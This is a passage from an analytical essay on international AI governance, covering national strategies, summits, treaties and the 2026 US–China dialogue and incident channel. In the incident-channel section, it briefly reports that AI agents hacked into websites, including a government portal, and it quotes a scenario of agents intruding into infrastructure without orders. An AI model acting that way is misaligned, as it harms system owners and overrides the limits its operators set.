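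China and the United States each had a topic to themselves. A later summary, *Global cooperation on AI governance under way* (Singh, 2026), described both strategies as concerned mainly with global dominance, research and scientific expertise. But Canada also had its own topic, so a separate topic does not necessarily indicate rivalry. The American topic also included benchmarking, bias testing and federalism, which do not seem aimed at dominance.

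Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, got a very different result. They scored the latest strategy from each of 56 countries on eight themes (ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate) and grouped countries with similar profiles.

| Country | Singh and colleagues | Antoine and Chalmers |
|---|---|---|
| China | A topic of its own | Grouped with India, Japan, Singapore and Estonia, among others |
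| United States | A topic of its own | Grouped with Britain, Italy, Brazil and Bangladesh, among others |
| Canada | A topic of its own | Grouped with France, Germany and Saudi Arabia, among others |
| Japan | A topic shared with South Korea | Grouped with China, in a different cluster from South Korea |
| Germany | A topic shared with the EU and 29 other countries | Grouped with France, in a different cluster from Italy and Sweden |

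The methods explain much of the difference. Topic modelling builds its categories from the documents' own vocabulary, so unusual wording sets a country apart. Antoine and Chalmers placed every country on the same eight scales, where China and Japan can look alike because both stress growth and public services. We can't learn much from either method about whether two governments' aims are compatible, since two governments that stress growth equally could be partners or rivals.

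Where a country is placed also depends on which document is used. Antoine and Chalmers used the American AI Action Plan of 2025, and they acknowledge that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States elsewhere on their map.

Both maps do show that neither superpower leads a bloc of countries with strategies like its own. This is evidence against the idea that countries have already split into the rival camps of Drezner's theory, at least in their stated strategies.

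### Rival stories about leadership

Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) compared the United States, China and the EU through pairwise case studies in *How national narratives drive AI policy*, a review in the *MIT Science Policy Review*. They argue that policies diverge partly because of national narratives, the stories that people tell about their history, their identity and the proper role of government in technology. When two powers' narratives clash, they say, the resulting tension makes wider agreements harder. They want policymakers to learn one another's narratives and, failing that, to look for narrow technical areas where practical needs coincide.

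*Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) analyses the setting, characters and plot of the narratives in 81 official documents from the United States, China and the EU, dated 2016 to mid-2023. In the American narrative, the United States is a leader under challenge that must not lose the race to China. The Chinese narrative is about national rejuvenation and becoming an AI superpower by 2030. In the EU's narrative, the EU is content to be one leader among several and treats trustworthy AI as its trademark.

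Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues found the greatest risk of confrontation in hardware, data and computing infrastructure. Research had less potential for conflict because the powers depend on one another, and work on standards involved both rivalry and cooperation. They also think the powers want the status of AI leader for its own sake. If so, some conflicts will be hard to settle with side payments, because only one state can be first.

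It is hard to tell from such documents whether a narrative led a government to adopt a policy or justifies one it wanted anyway. For example, a country with the best chips has good reason to claim that its leadership in AI protects the free world.

### Where American and Chinese documents overlap

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, made the most detailed comparison of the two countries. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and legal experts. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own public. After coding 430 passages in the original languages, they graded how far the two sides' views overlapped:

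| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting interested groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unfamiliar conditions, bias, decisions that nobody can explain, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | External audits, licensing and registration, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
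| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, controls on inputs, liability, pilots and testbeds |

The two sides overlapped at least moderately on seven of the eight risks, but on only seven of the twelve ways of governing them. The two ways with strong overlap would cost a government almost nothing, while overlap was weak on liability and disclosure, which can be expensive for companies. The pattern has exceptions, since licensing can also be expensive. A weak grade may also mean only that the two sides emphasised different things. Weak overlap on disclosure could still matter, because even an incident channel depends on disclosure.

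Much of the American half of the sample is out of date. Of its 189 passages, 161 come from federal executive bodies, and many of those are from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the second Trump administration rescinded.

According to a more recent opinion piece, which GCSP republished from Forbes in July 2026, four dangers recur in the policies of the major powers: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. The evidence includes Chinese standards, a South Korean law, an American draft bill and a company framework from the United Arab Emirates, so only some of it is binding.

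The claim is most convincing for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, although one Chinese standard mentioned such weapons in 2024 and a later draft removed the mention. It is weaker for AI persuasion and loss of control. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the Chinese texts gave limited recognition to persuasion as a danger and discussed loss of control much less than the American texts did. Newer Chinese frameworks may have narrowed that gap.

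### What shared words are worth

A government can name a danger without committing to anything, so these studies are weak evidence of how much it would give up to prevent that danger. Even a call for cooperation may be weak evidence. In July 2025, the Trump administration published a policy built on deregulation and technological supremacy, and within days China called for international cooperation. Davutoğlu, in *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, sees both documents as bids for legitimacy. A country that is second in AI has reason to favour joint rules even if it would not obey them.

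Governments can also use the same words to mean different things. Participants in the research for *Lost in Translation* (2026) thought that widely used ethics frameworks often fail to transfer to other places because they assume a particular culture's ideas of harm and fairness. Two governments that both endorse "fair AI" may not discover that they disagree about fairness until they draft a test for it.

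The losses governments have already accepted show what they are willing to sacrifice for more clearly than their stated priorities do. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China although its companies lose sales. China enforces political content rules although they burden its own AI developers and helped drive out Google and Meta. Both governments have accepted these losses to protect positions that divide them. Comparable sacrifices for a shared rule would be much better evidence of willingness to cooperate than another list of common priorities.

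### Disagreement about what AI is

Nagar, in Foreign Policy's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026), thinks most writers overlook a third obstacle besides interests and values, which is that governments disagree about what AI is. Some people use the term for chatbots, others for ordinary machine learning, and others for a future superintelligence. People also disagree about how quickly AI will change the world. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects modest economic effects over decades, while Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to rapidly transform nearly everything.

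Such beliefs can block an agreement even between states with identical interests and values. Suppose a testing rule would cost each of two states 4 and might prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 200 (both numbers are invented). State A thinks the rule removes a 5% chance of disaster, so it expects the rule to save it 10 and accepts. State B thinks it removes only a 1% chance, so it expects to save 2 and refuses. A could pay B to join, but producing good evidence about the danger might be cheaper.

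Nagar's examples are individuals, however, so they do not show which governments hold which view. According to Turobov, the US government measures AI leadership by computing power, market value and the performance of its best models, while the Chinese government measures it by how widely public services and industry use AI. Each government uses measures that suit its own country.

Disagreement about how to define AI is easier to handle than disagreement about speed, because negotiators can base a rule on a compute threshold without settling what AI is. They still need similar views of the danger to agree on how strict the rule should be.

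### Telling values from interests

One way to separate interests from values is to imagine that the United States and China swapped places in the AI industry. The United States would then have reason to oppose the chip controls it now imposes, and China might want some of its own, so the dispute over chip controls is mainly about interests. China would probably still restrict political speech, and the United States would probably still object, which suggests a conflict of values.

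The history of the chip controls fits this reading. They began under Trump in 2020, the Biden administration expanded them four times, and the second Trump administration signalled that it would simplify rather than abolish them. Meanwhile, official language about AI safety changed a great deal. The desire for a lead also makes American positions hard to combine. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) points out that limiting the release of powerful models would require cooperation with China, which Anthropic wants to deny advanced chips.

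Privacy was the only risk on which Siddiqui and colleagues found weak overlap, and American documents gave more attention to technologies that protect personal data. This difference is harder to interpret because access to personal data is useful to companies and security services, so a government's position on privacy can reflect interests as well as values.

Conflicts of value may be less of an obstacle than they appear, because many concern matters on which states do not need a common rule. China can filter chatbots at home while other countries do not. Such differences cost companies money, but they do not make a cyberattack or an engineered disease more likely. Competition for the lead in frontier AI, by contrast, directly affects the measures that would address those dangers.

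### Agreeing for different reasons

States with different values can support the same measure. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept a rule without agreeing on the principle behind it. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one. They propose similar agreements in AI policy, but between researchers who worry about present harms and those who worry about distant ones, rather than between states.

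ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argue in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* that mistrust between East Asia and Europe or North America comes more from misunderstanding, and less from fundamental disagreement, than people suppose. Where real differences exist, states can still agree on practical matters, and they do not need common standards for everything. Health care may call for regional rules, while automated targeting in war needs international ones. The paper draws on a 2019 workshop of scholars from Britain, China and Japan, many of whom already worked across borders, so it may be too hopeful about governments. Better understanding can also expose a disagreement that vague language had hidden.

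One possible subject for such an agreement is the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. American policy under Biden required developers to report how they protected the weights of powerful models. Chinese companies and standards bodies also wrote about preventing theft and leaks. The two countries could adopt the same security standard even if each fears the other's spies.

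Testing is harder to agree on because a test's purpose determines what it measures. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a benchmark from a Chinese state-linked think tank that put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Under the Biden order, the concern was how much AI adds to what a weapon-maker could already do with the internet. A model that is able to explain how to make a nerve agent, but has safeguards that make it refuse, could pass a content test and still fail a capability test, since a thief might remove the safeguards. Two governments could therefore sign a rule requiring "testing for chemical risks" and then reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

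Cases the drafters did not foresee cause similar trouble, because officials usually extend a rule by asking what it is for. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose building AI rules on widely accepted protections from harm, such as the right to life, and leaving disputed cases to adjudication. That could work if states trusted the judges, but rivals seldom let an outside court decide questions of security. Bajgar and Horenovsky set military uses aside.

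A measure can also outlast the original reason for it, though often in a weaker form. After the Biden order lapsed, American policy returned to pre-release testing in June 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days of access to new frontier models. The scheme centres on cybersecurity, whereas the Biden order also covered chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

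None of this helps when the measure would leave one side worse off. The United States and China both want to lead in frontier AI, largely for the same reasons of security, wealth and status. Even if they agreed on why leadership matters, they might still be unable to agree on who should lead.

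## What states have agreed on AI since 2023

Since 2023, governments have issued more than a dozen joint statements on AI and opened one treaty for signature. Rivals have signed several of these texts together. But Downs, Rocke and Barsoom pointed out that a state can keep a promise perfectly if it only promised what it already planned to do. Governments' actions before and after signing, and the texts they refused to sign, are therefore better evidence than the signatures.

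### Bletchley, Seoul and the safety institutes

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. The declaration is not binding, and none of its commitments is precise enough to check.

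The summit still had some effect. The participants backed the scientific assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report* and agreed to hold more summits. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Britain had set up a task force for this work months earlier, so the summit probably affected the timing of its institute more than the decision to create one. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, backed a separate statement on testing models before release.

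South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. They hoped to have these ready for the following summit in Paris, but governments adopted none there. China took part in the Seoul talks but did not sign, for reasons that are unclear. It may have been unwilling to commit to saying which models are too dangerous, which is a bigger step than acknowledging a danger, or it may have objected to the United States and its allies leading the process.

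Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, separately promised in Seoul to publish frameworks setting out which risks they considered intolerable and how they would respond to them. The promise required nothing of governments and little of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had such frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did not, and they published theirs around the February 2025 deadline. xAI published a draft. These publications are some of the clearest evidence that a voluntary text on AI changed anyone's conduct, although they do not show that the companies build their models differently.

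In November 2024, nine countries and the EU started an international network of AI safety institutes. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Members compare their methods and have tested models together, beginning with one from Meta. Agreeing on test methods is close to a coordination problem, because each institute gains from comparable results and has little reason to use a different method in secret.

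The network survived the change of government in Washington in 2025, which suggests that its members find it useful. However, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network later dropped "safety" from its name too. China remained outside, so the network does not show whether rivals would share test results.

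### A treaty with wide exceptions

The only binding treaty devoted to AI is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. China and Russia took no part in the negotiations.

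The drafters won this support by leaving many decisions to each party. The convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. Each party must apply the convention's rules to public authorities but may choose other measures for private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. The parties report to one another on what they have done, and the convention does not provide for inspectors.

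The treaty binds signatories only once they ratify it and it enters into force, which requires five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Ratification has been much slower than signing. The EU would have little to change if it ratified, because its AI Act already goes further on most points. The treaty would have more effect in a country without such a law, if its government chose to apply the rules to companies.

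The negotiators got a binding agreement by giving up much of the content that would have been burdensome to obey, which is roughly what the theory of depth predicts.

### Refusals in Paris and at the United Nations

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the statement that closed the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. They endorsed AI that is open, inclusive, transparent and sustainable. The United States and Britain refused to sign. US Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

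The two governments therefore refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. The American government wanted less international governance, and the British wanted a more specific text. Neither can have feared the burden of compliance, since the statement contained no enforceable requirements. Even so, signing would have hurt the Trump administration politically, because it had just revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI and would have been endorsing the approach it had campaigned against.

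In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on capacity building, both without a vote. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, again by consensus. The panel summarises research on non-military uses of AI and does not prescribe policy. All UN members can take part in the dialogue, but it cannot make decisions that bind them.

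The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The American vote is hard to explain by what the panel could make the United States do, since a shared scientific report is among the least demanding measures available and the United States had supported one at Bletchley. Martin's argument that powerful states choose the institutions that serve them fits better, because the United States has only one of the 193 votes in the General Assembly.

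India held the fourth summit in the series in New Delhi later that month. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The text focused on access to AI, skills and economic growth, and the projects attached to it were voluntary. The American administration that had refused to sign in Paris could accept it without changing any policy.

Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled, while the declarations devoted less and less space to severe risks. The coalition models predict this pattern because modest aims attract more members. But each host also chose its summit's focus, and France and India cared more about investment and access than Britain had, so the trend is weak evidence for the models.

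### Human control of weapons

Governments have found it easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons than over military AI in general. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The United States had already made this promise with Britain and France in 2022, so it made no new concession. China had not, although American officials had been pressing it to do so, so the statement was at least a new public position for China.

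Neither government can check the other's nuclear command software. Both may still keep their promise not to let a machine start a nuclear war, because a government has little to gain from breaking it. If that is why they keep it, the promise prevents very little that either government wanted to do.

Broader texts on military AI have lost support as they became more detailed. The United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use at a conference in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the more specific "blueprint" that about 60 countries supported in Seoul in September 2024. At the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

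### The United States and China resume talks

Official US–China talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024. US officials raised Chinese misuse of AI, Chinese officials objected to US restrictions on their industry, and the two sides held no second meeting under Biden. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to try again when Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Former US officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This gives Washington a reason to attend, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say little, much as fear of exposure has limited arms inspections.

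One stated aim of the renewed contacts was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminal gangs and terrorist groups. Relative gains hardly matter for this aim, because if a gang fails to obtain a model it could use to attack hospitals, both countries are safer and neither gains an advantage over the other.

Agreement on the aim does not settle who must do what. American companies mostly sell access to models they keep on their own servers, while several leading Chinese companies publish their model weights for anyone to download. A strict rule against letting dangerous models reach criminals would therefore require China's industry to change more. The US and Chinese governments also disagree about where the danger comes from. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models and that an American lead is the best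 defence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

In early December, News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reported that China had proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained with sensitive data. These controls would restrict Chinese companies without any promise from the United States in return. But they may also keep Chinese technology from foreign rivals, so they are not clear evidence of a shared goal.

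### The September agreement

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. US Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site UDN. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent described the meeting as very successful, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

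Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. Even so, when Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote about the visit as it ended, they described a summit without a formal AI agreement. The two governments published their accounts the next day. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the Chinese state news agency listed two results:

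- a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November
- a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

The White House described much the same results, according to a comparison by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. As reported, neither account included a duty to keep models from non-state actors, so the September agreement had no rule to carry out that aim.

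The accounts differed on other points, and the differences grew in November:

| Matter | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" throughout |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| Military use (November) | No major military operation without a human involved | AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of military operations |

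The first two differences, over terminology and dates, carry some meaning even though they look trivial. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported the White House claim that both leaders had accepted Trump's preferred term, but Chinese official reports in English kept using the old one. If two governments cannot give the same account of what to call the subject, outsiders should be careful about reading shared commitments into their separate statements. The dates matter less, because the American deadline reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) only allowed for an earlier meeting.

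At the summit, the two countries also made a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) noted that China's one-page statement gave few details and the visit brought no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, thought the working-level contacts were still important because they could make the relationship depend less on the two leaders.

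### What the incident channel would need

An incident channel addresses an assurance problem. The Straits Times quoted the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagined AI agents breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without orders from anyone. The victim might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. The scenario was plausible, since OpenAI had recently acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. Both governments would want the victim to learn the truth, and the channel would let the state where the agents came from explain quickly.

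The explanation helps only if the other side believes it, so the channel works better if each side can support its warnings with evidence or has a record of giving honest warnings.

Negotiators also have to decide what counts as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term covered a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. A Chinese commentary, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, set out a fuller list of open questions, and reported a source close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short in September. The two countries planned to take up specific matters in November. The commentary proposed three:

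- common categories and grades of risk, so that both sides mean the same thing by a "major" risk or a serious loss of control
- reporting rules that fix which events governments must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if they do not
- a wider framework in which China participates fully and other countries have a say.

The second proposal would make using the channel mandatory. It would also require each government to get the information from its own companies, but Lee and Hedlin pointed out that the United States has no specific federal law to ensure this. According to the commentary, California state senator Jerry McNerney said his state could go first while federal cooperation moved slowly. California can regulate companies within its borders, but it cannot commit the United States to sharing information with China.

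This order of events fits Fearon's account of bargaining. In September, the two sides settled what they could agree on quickly and postponed the definitions, over which their interests differ more. Without definitions, each government can join the agreement before settling what it would have to reveal, but either can also stay silent about an embarrassing accident on the grounds that it did not count.

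### November in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted to exchange testing practices with China, guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

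Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips on rented servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi and Trump still met on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI and chips, and that both sides might start there to build trust.

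The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the Chinese government's website, contains only Xi's remark that the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included the military understanding.

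It is also unclear what the understanding would require. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. If an operation involved 200 strikes and each confirmation took three minutes (both numbers are invented), confirming them one after another would take ten hours instead of the three minutes needed for a single approval. Requiring confirmation of every strike would remove much of the speed for which an army wanted AI, while requiring only a single approval would hardly change how it fights.

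Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. He feared that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure would come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. No method of checking it is public.

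The Shenzhen meeting was separate from the round of AI talks planned for November. UDN reported that the round was set for 27 November and that officials were preparing it within the trade consultations. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described the round as due that month and suggested that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. News searches found no report that the round took place and no announcement of a result. The officials may have met privately or postponed the meeting.

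Relations were tense again by early December. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said countries that abuse export controls were creating a "technological iron curtain", according to A News. The new American restrictions had reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models. The same officials handle AI and trade, so they can offer concessions in one to get agreement in the other, but a dispute over chips or tariffs can also delay the safety talks.

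### The record in one table

| Agreement | Who joined and who did not | Binding? | Can others check compliance? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No | No | A shared scientific report and further summits |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; China did not sign | No | No | The promised thresholds did not follow |
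| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, one of them Chinese | No | In part, because the frameworks are public | Several companies published their first frameworks |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and others; not China | Once in force, on states that ratify | Through reports to other parties | Little for the EU; elsewhere it depends on ratification |
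| Biden–Xi nuclear statement, 2024 | The United States and China | No | No | A new public position for China |
| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU; not China | No | Members can compare test results | Joint tests and shared methods |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, including China; the United States and Britain refused | No | No | No clear change |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | All members by consensus; the United States later voted against the panel's membership | No | Not applicable | A new expert body and forum |
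| A Coruña military declaration, 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present; not the United States or China | No | No | No clear change |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No | No | Voluntary projects |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The United States and China | No | Each can see whether the other answers, but not what it leaves out | One exchange before the summit; the channel was still in development in mid-November |
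| US–China military understanding, November 2026 | Both, by the American account | No | No | Nothing visible, and no written text |

### Cheap promises and telling refusals

The record fits two explanations. States may begin with measures that require little of them and move on to more demanding ones as trust grows. Or they may agree only to what they would have done anyway, in which case these agreements will not lead to more demanding ones. Under either explanation, most agreements would require little, so counting such agreements cannot show which explanation is right.

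Some agreements since 2023 have led to real changes. The Bletchley summit led governments to support a joint scientific report that probably no country would have produced alone in the same form. After the Seoul summit, several companies wrote safety frameworks they had not had before. AI safety institutes test models together. These agreements produced information and organisations, but no government gave up a capability it wanted or opened a secret programme to a rival as a result.

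There is also little sign of the steady progress we would expect if the first explanation were right. States never produced the thresholds they planned in Seoul. Support for military declarations fell as their terms became more exact. US–China talks lapsed for two years after Geneva, then resumed at a modest level. However, three years is a short time, and arms control talks between the superpowers took longer to produce limits.

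So far, states seem to have agreed only on measures that require little of them, but some governments have refused even texts that would have required almost nothing. The Trump administration rejected texts at the UN and in Paris but was willing to discuss testing and incidents with China, the United States' main rival. It objected less to the subject than to a forum in which many states would share control. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. A measure that depends on a UN body therefore faces American resistance even when it requires little, while a similar exchange between two governments may not.

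The United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration, but the absence of a text on military AI is more informative. In 2024, when Biden was president, both countries' official statements supported human control of nuclear weapons. Two years later, when the issue was broader military operations, they published nothing similar. Drafting may have taken too long, but the pattern is what one would expect if both armed forces see more advantage in automating ordinary operations than a nuclear launch.

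At a forum in Hong Kong, Chinese advisers rejected recent American calls to slow AI development, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee, said that development mattered more than anything else, and wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. These advisers are experts, not negotiators, but they were more open to reporting requirements than to limits on development. Washington made a similar distinction when it offered talks on incidents and testing while tightening its chip controls three days before the leaders met.

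## Which AI measures cost states least and which cost most

The diplomatic record covers only the measures that governments have been willing to discuss. Two expert assessments help to rank the others. Dennis and colleagues asked which parts of AI governance benefit most from international action. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked which kinds of safety research two rivals could pursue together without endangering themselves. The first mostly concerns what states lose by acting separately, and the second part of what they risk by acting together. Judging whether states will agree on a measure requires both.

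### What states lose by acting alone

Dennis and colleagues examined nine policy areas in the governance of data, compute and models. In each, they looked for four conditions that give states a reason to act internationally: harm across borders, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability, the need for national systems to work together. These largely match the components of divergence cost, so the framework mostly measures that cost. It gave these results:

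| Benefit of international action | Policy areas |
|---|---|
| Strong | Oversight of compute providers, content provenance, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols |
| Lower or mixed | Data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution, bias mitigation |

Content provenance means records of where a picture, video or text came from, and data provenance means such records for a model's training data. For the second group, Dennis and colleagues recommend national rules or a lighter form of international action.

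In all five strong areas, a gap in one country's rules can defeat the rules of another. A customer whom one compute provider turns away can rent chips abroad, and a label that marks a video as AI-generated is of little use if foreign websites cannot read it. *Position* (2026), a paper on technical standards for AI, describes how, without common standards, the same system may count as low risk in one country and high risk in another, so its developer has to repeat assessments.

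A subject can be important and still get a low rating, as chip distribution does. Chips are among the main subjects of dispute between Washington and Beijing. A chip that goes to one country cannot go to another, and the United States restricts exports because it wants access to be unequal. A shared rule would remove the advantage that the restrictions are meant to create.

The framework is limited as a way to predict agreement because it rates the benefit to states in general, although some states may gain from the problem that a rule would solve. Suppose that lax rules in state B attract companies from state A, so that A loses 6 and B gains jobs worth 4 (both numbers are invented). A common rule would leave the two states better off by 2 in total, but B would refuse it unless A offered more than 4 in return. Regulatory arbitrage is therefore a good reason for international action, but governments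 that gain from it are likely to resist.

### What rivals risk by working together

Bucknall and colleagues first discuss why rivals cooperate on sensitive technology at all. One reason is that the leading state may gain by making its rival safer. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

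Scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors on AI safety. Governments have more to fear from such work, and Bucknall and colleagues sorted the dangers into four kinds:

- The research advances AI capabilities generally. Training models on human feedback, for example, was partly a safety technique, but it also made the models more useful.
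- The research helps the rival in particular, which worries the leader most.
- The work exposes secrets. To estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack could do to a power grid, researchers may have to know where the grid is weak.
- The work gives the rival an opening for sabotage, such as a hidden flaw in shared software.

These dangers are part of the adjustment cost. The first two can reduce a state's lead, and the second is a relative-gains problem. The framework leaves out value conflicts and costs to companies, so research that looks safe under it may still lead to a rule that a government dislikes.

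They then applied the four dangers to four areas of research:

| Area | Capabilities in general | Help to the rival | Secrets | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms (ways to check claims about AI systems) | Little danger, except where a check reveals something new about a model | Avoidable if the check covers only claims that both sides already know | Some danger, because the work may require details of chips or data centres | A rival could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
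| Protocols (written procedures and best practices) | Little danger, because they set down existing knowledge | Minimal where both sides already have the knowledge | Little danger if they avoid national security details | No direct danger, but states may bend a standard to favour their own industry |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Tools for safety research may also speed up other research | Some danger, although both sides get the same tools | Some danger if it builds on national systems | Rivals could misuse shared computers or tamper with them |
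| Evaluations (tests of what models can do) | Little direct danger | Methods that draw out a model's best performance can also improve it | High for cyberattack tests, low for tests of false or biased answers | Low for a shared set of questions, higher when testers get access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but that they need not avoid the latter two.

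The areas differ less than this ranking suggests. Verification research also risks sabotage and exposure, and some evaluation work seems safer than some verification work. Two governments could share a test for made-up facts in model output without revealing anything useful to a spy, but they could reveal a great deal by jointly designing a tamper-proof AI chip. The specific project may therefore matter more than its area.

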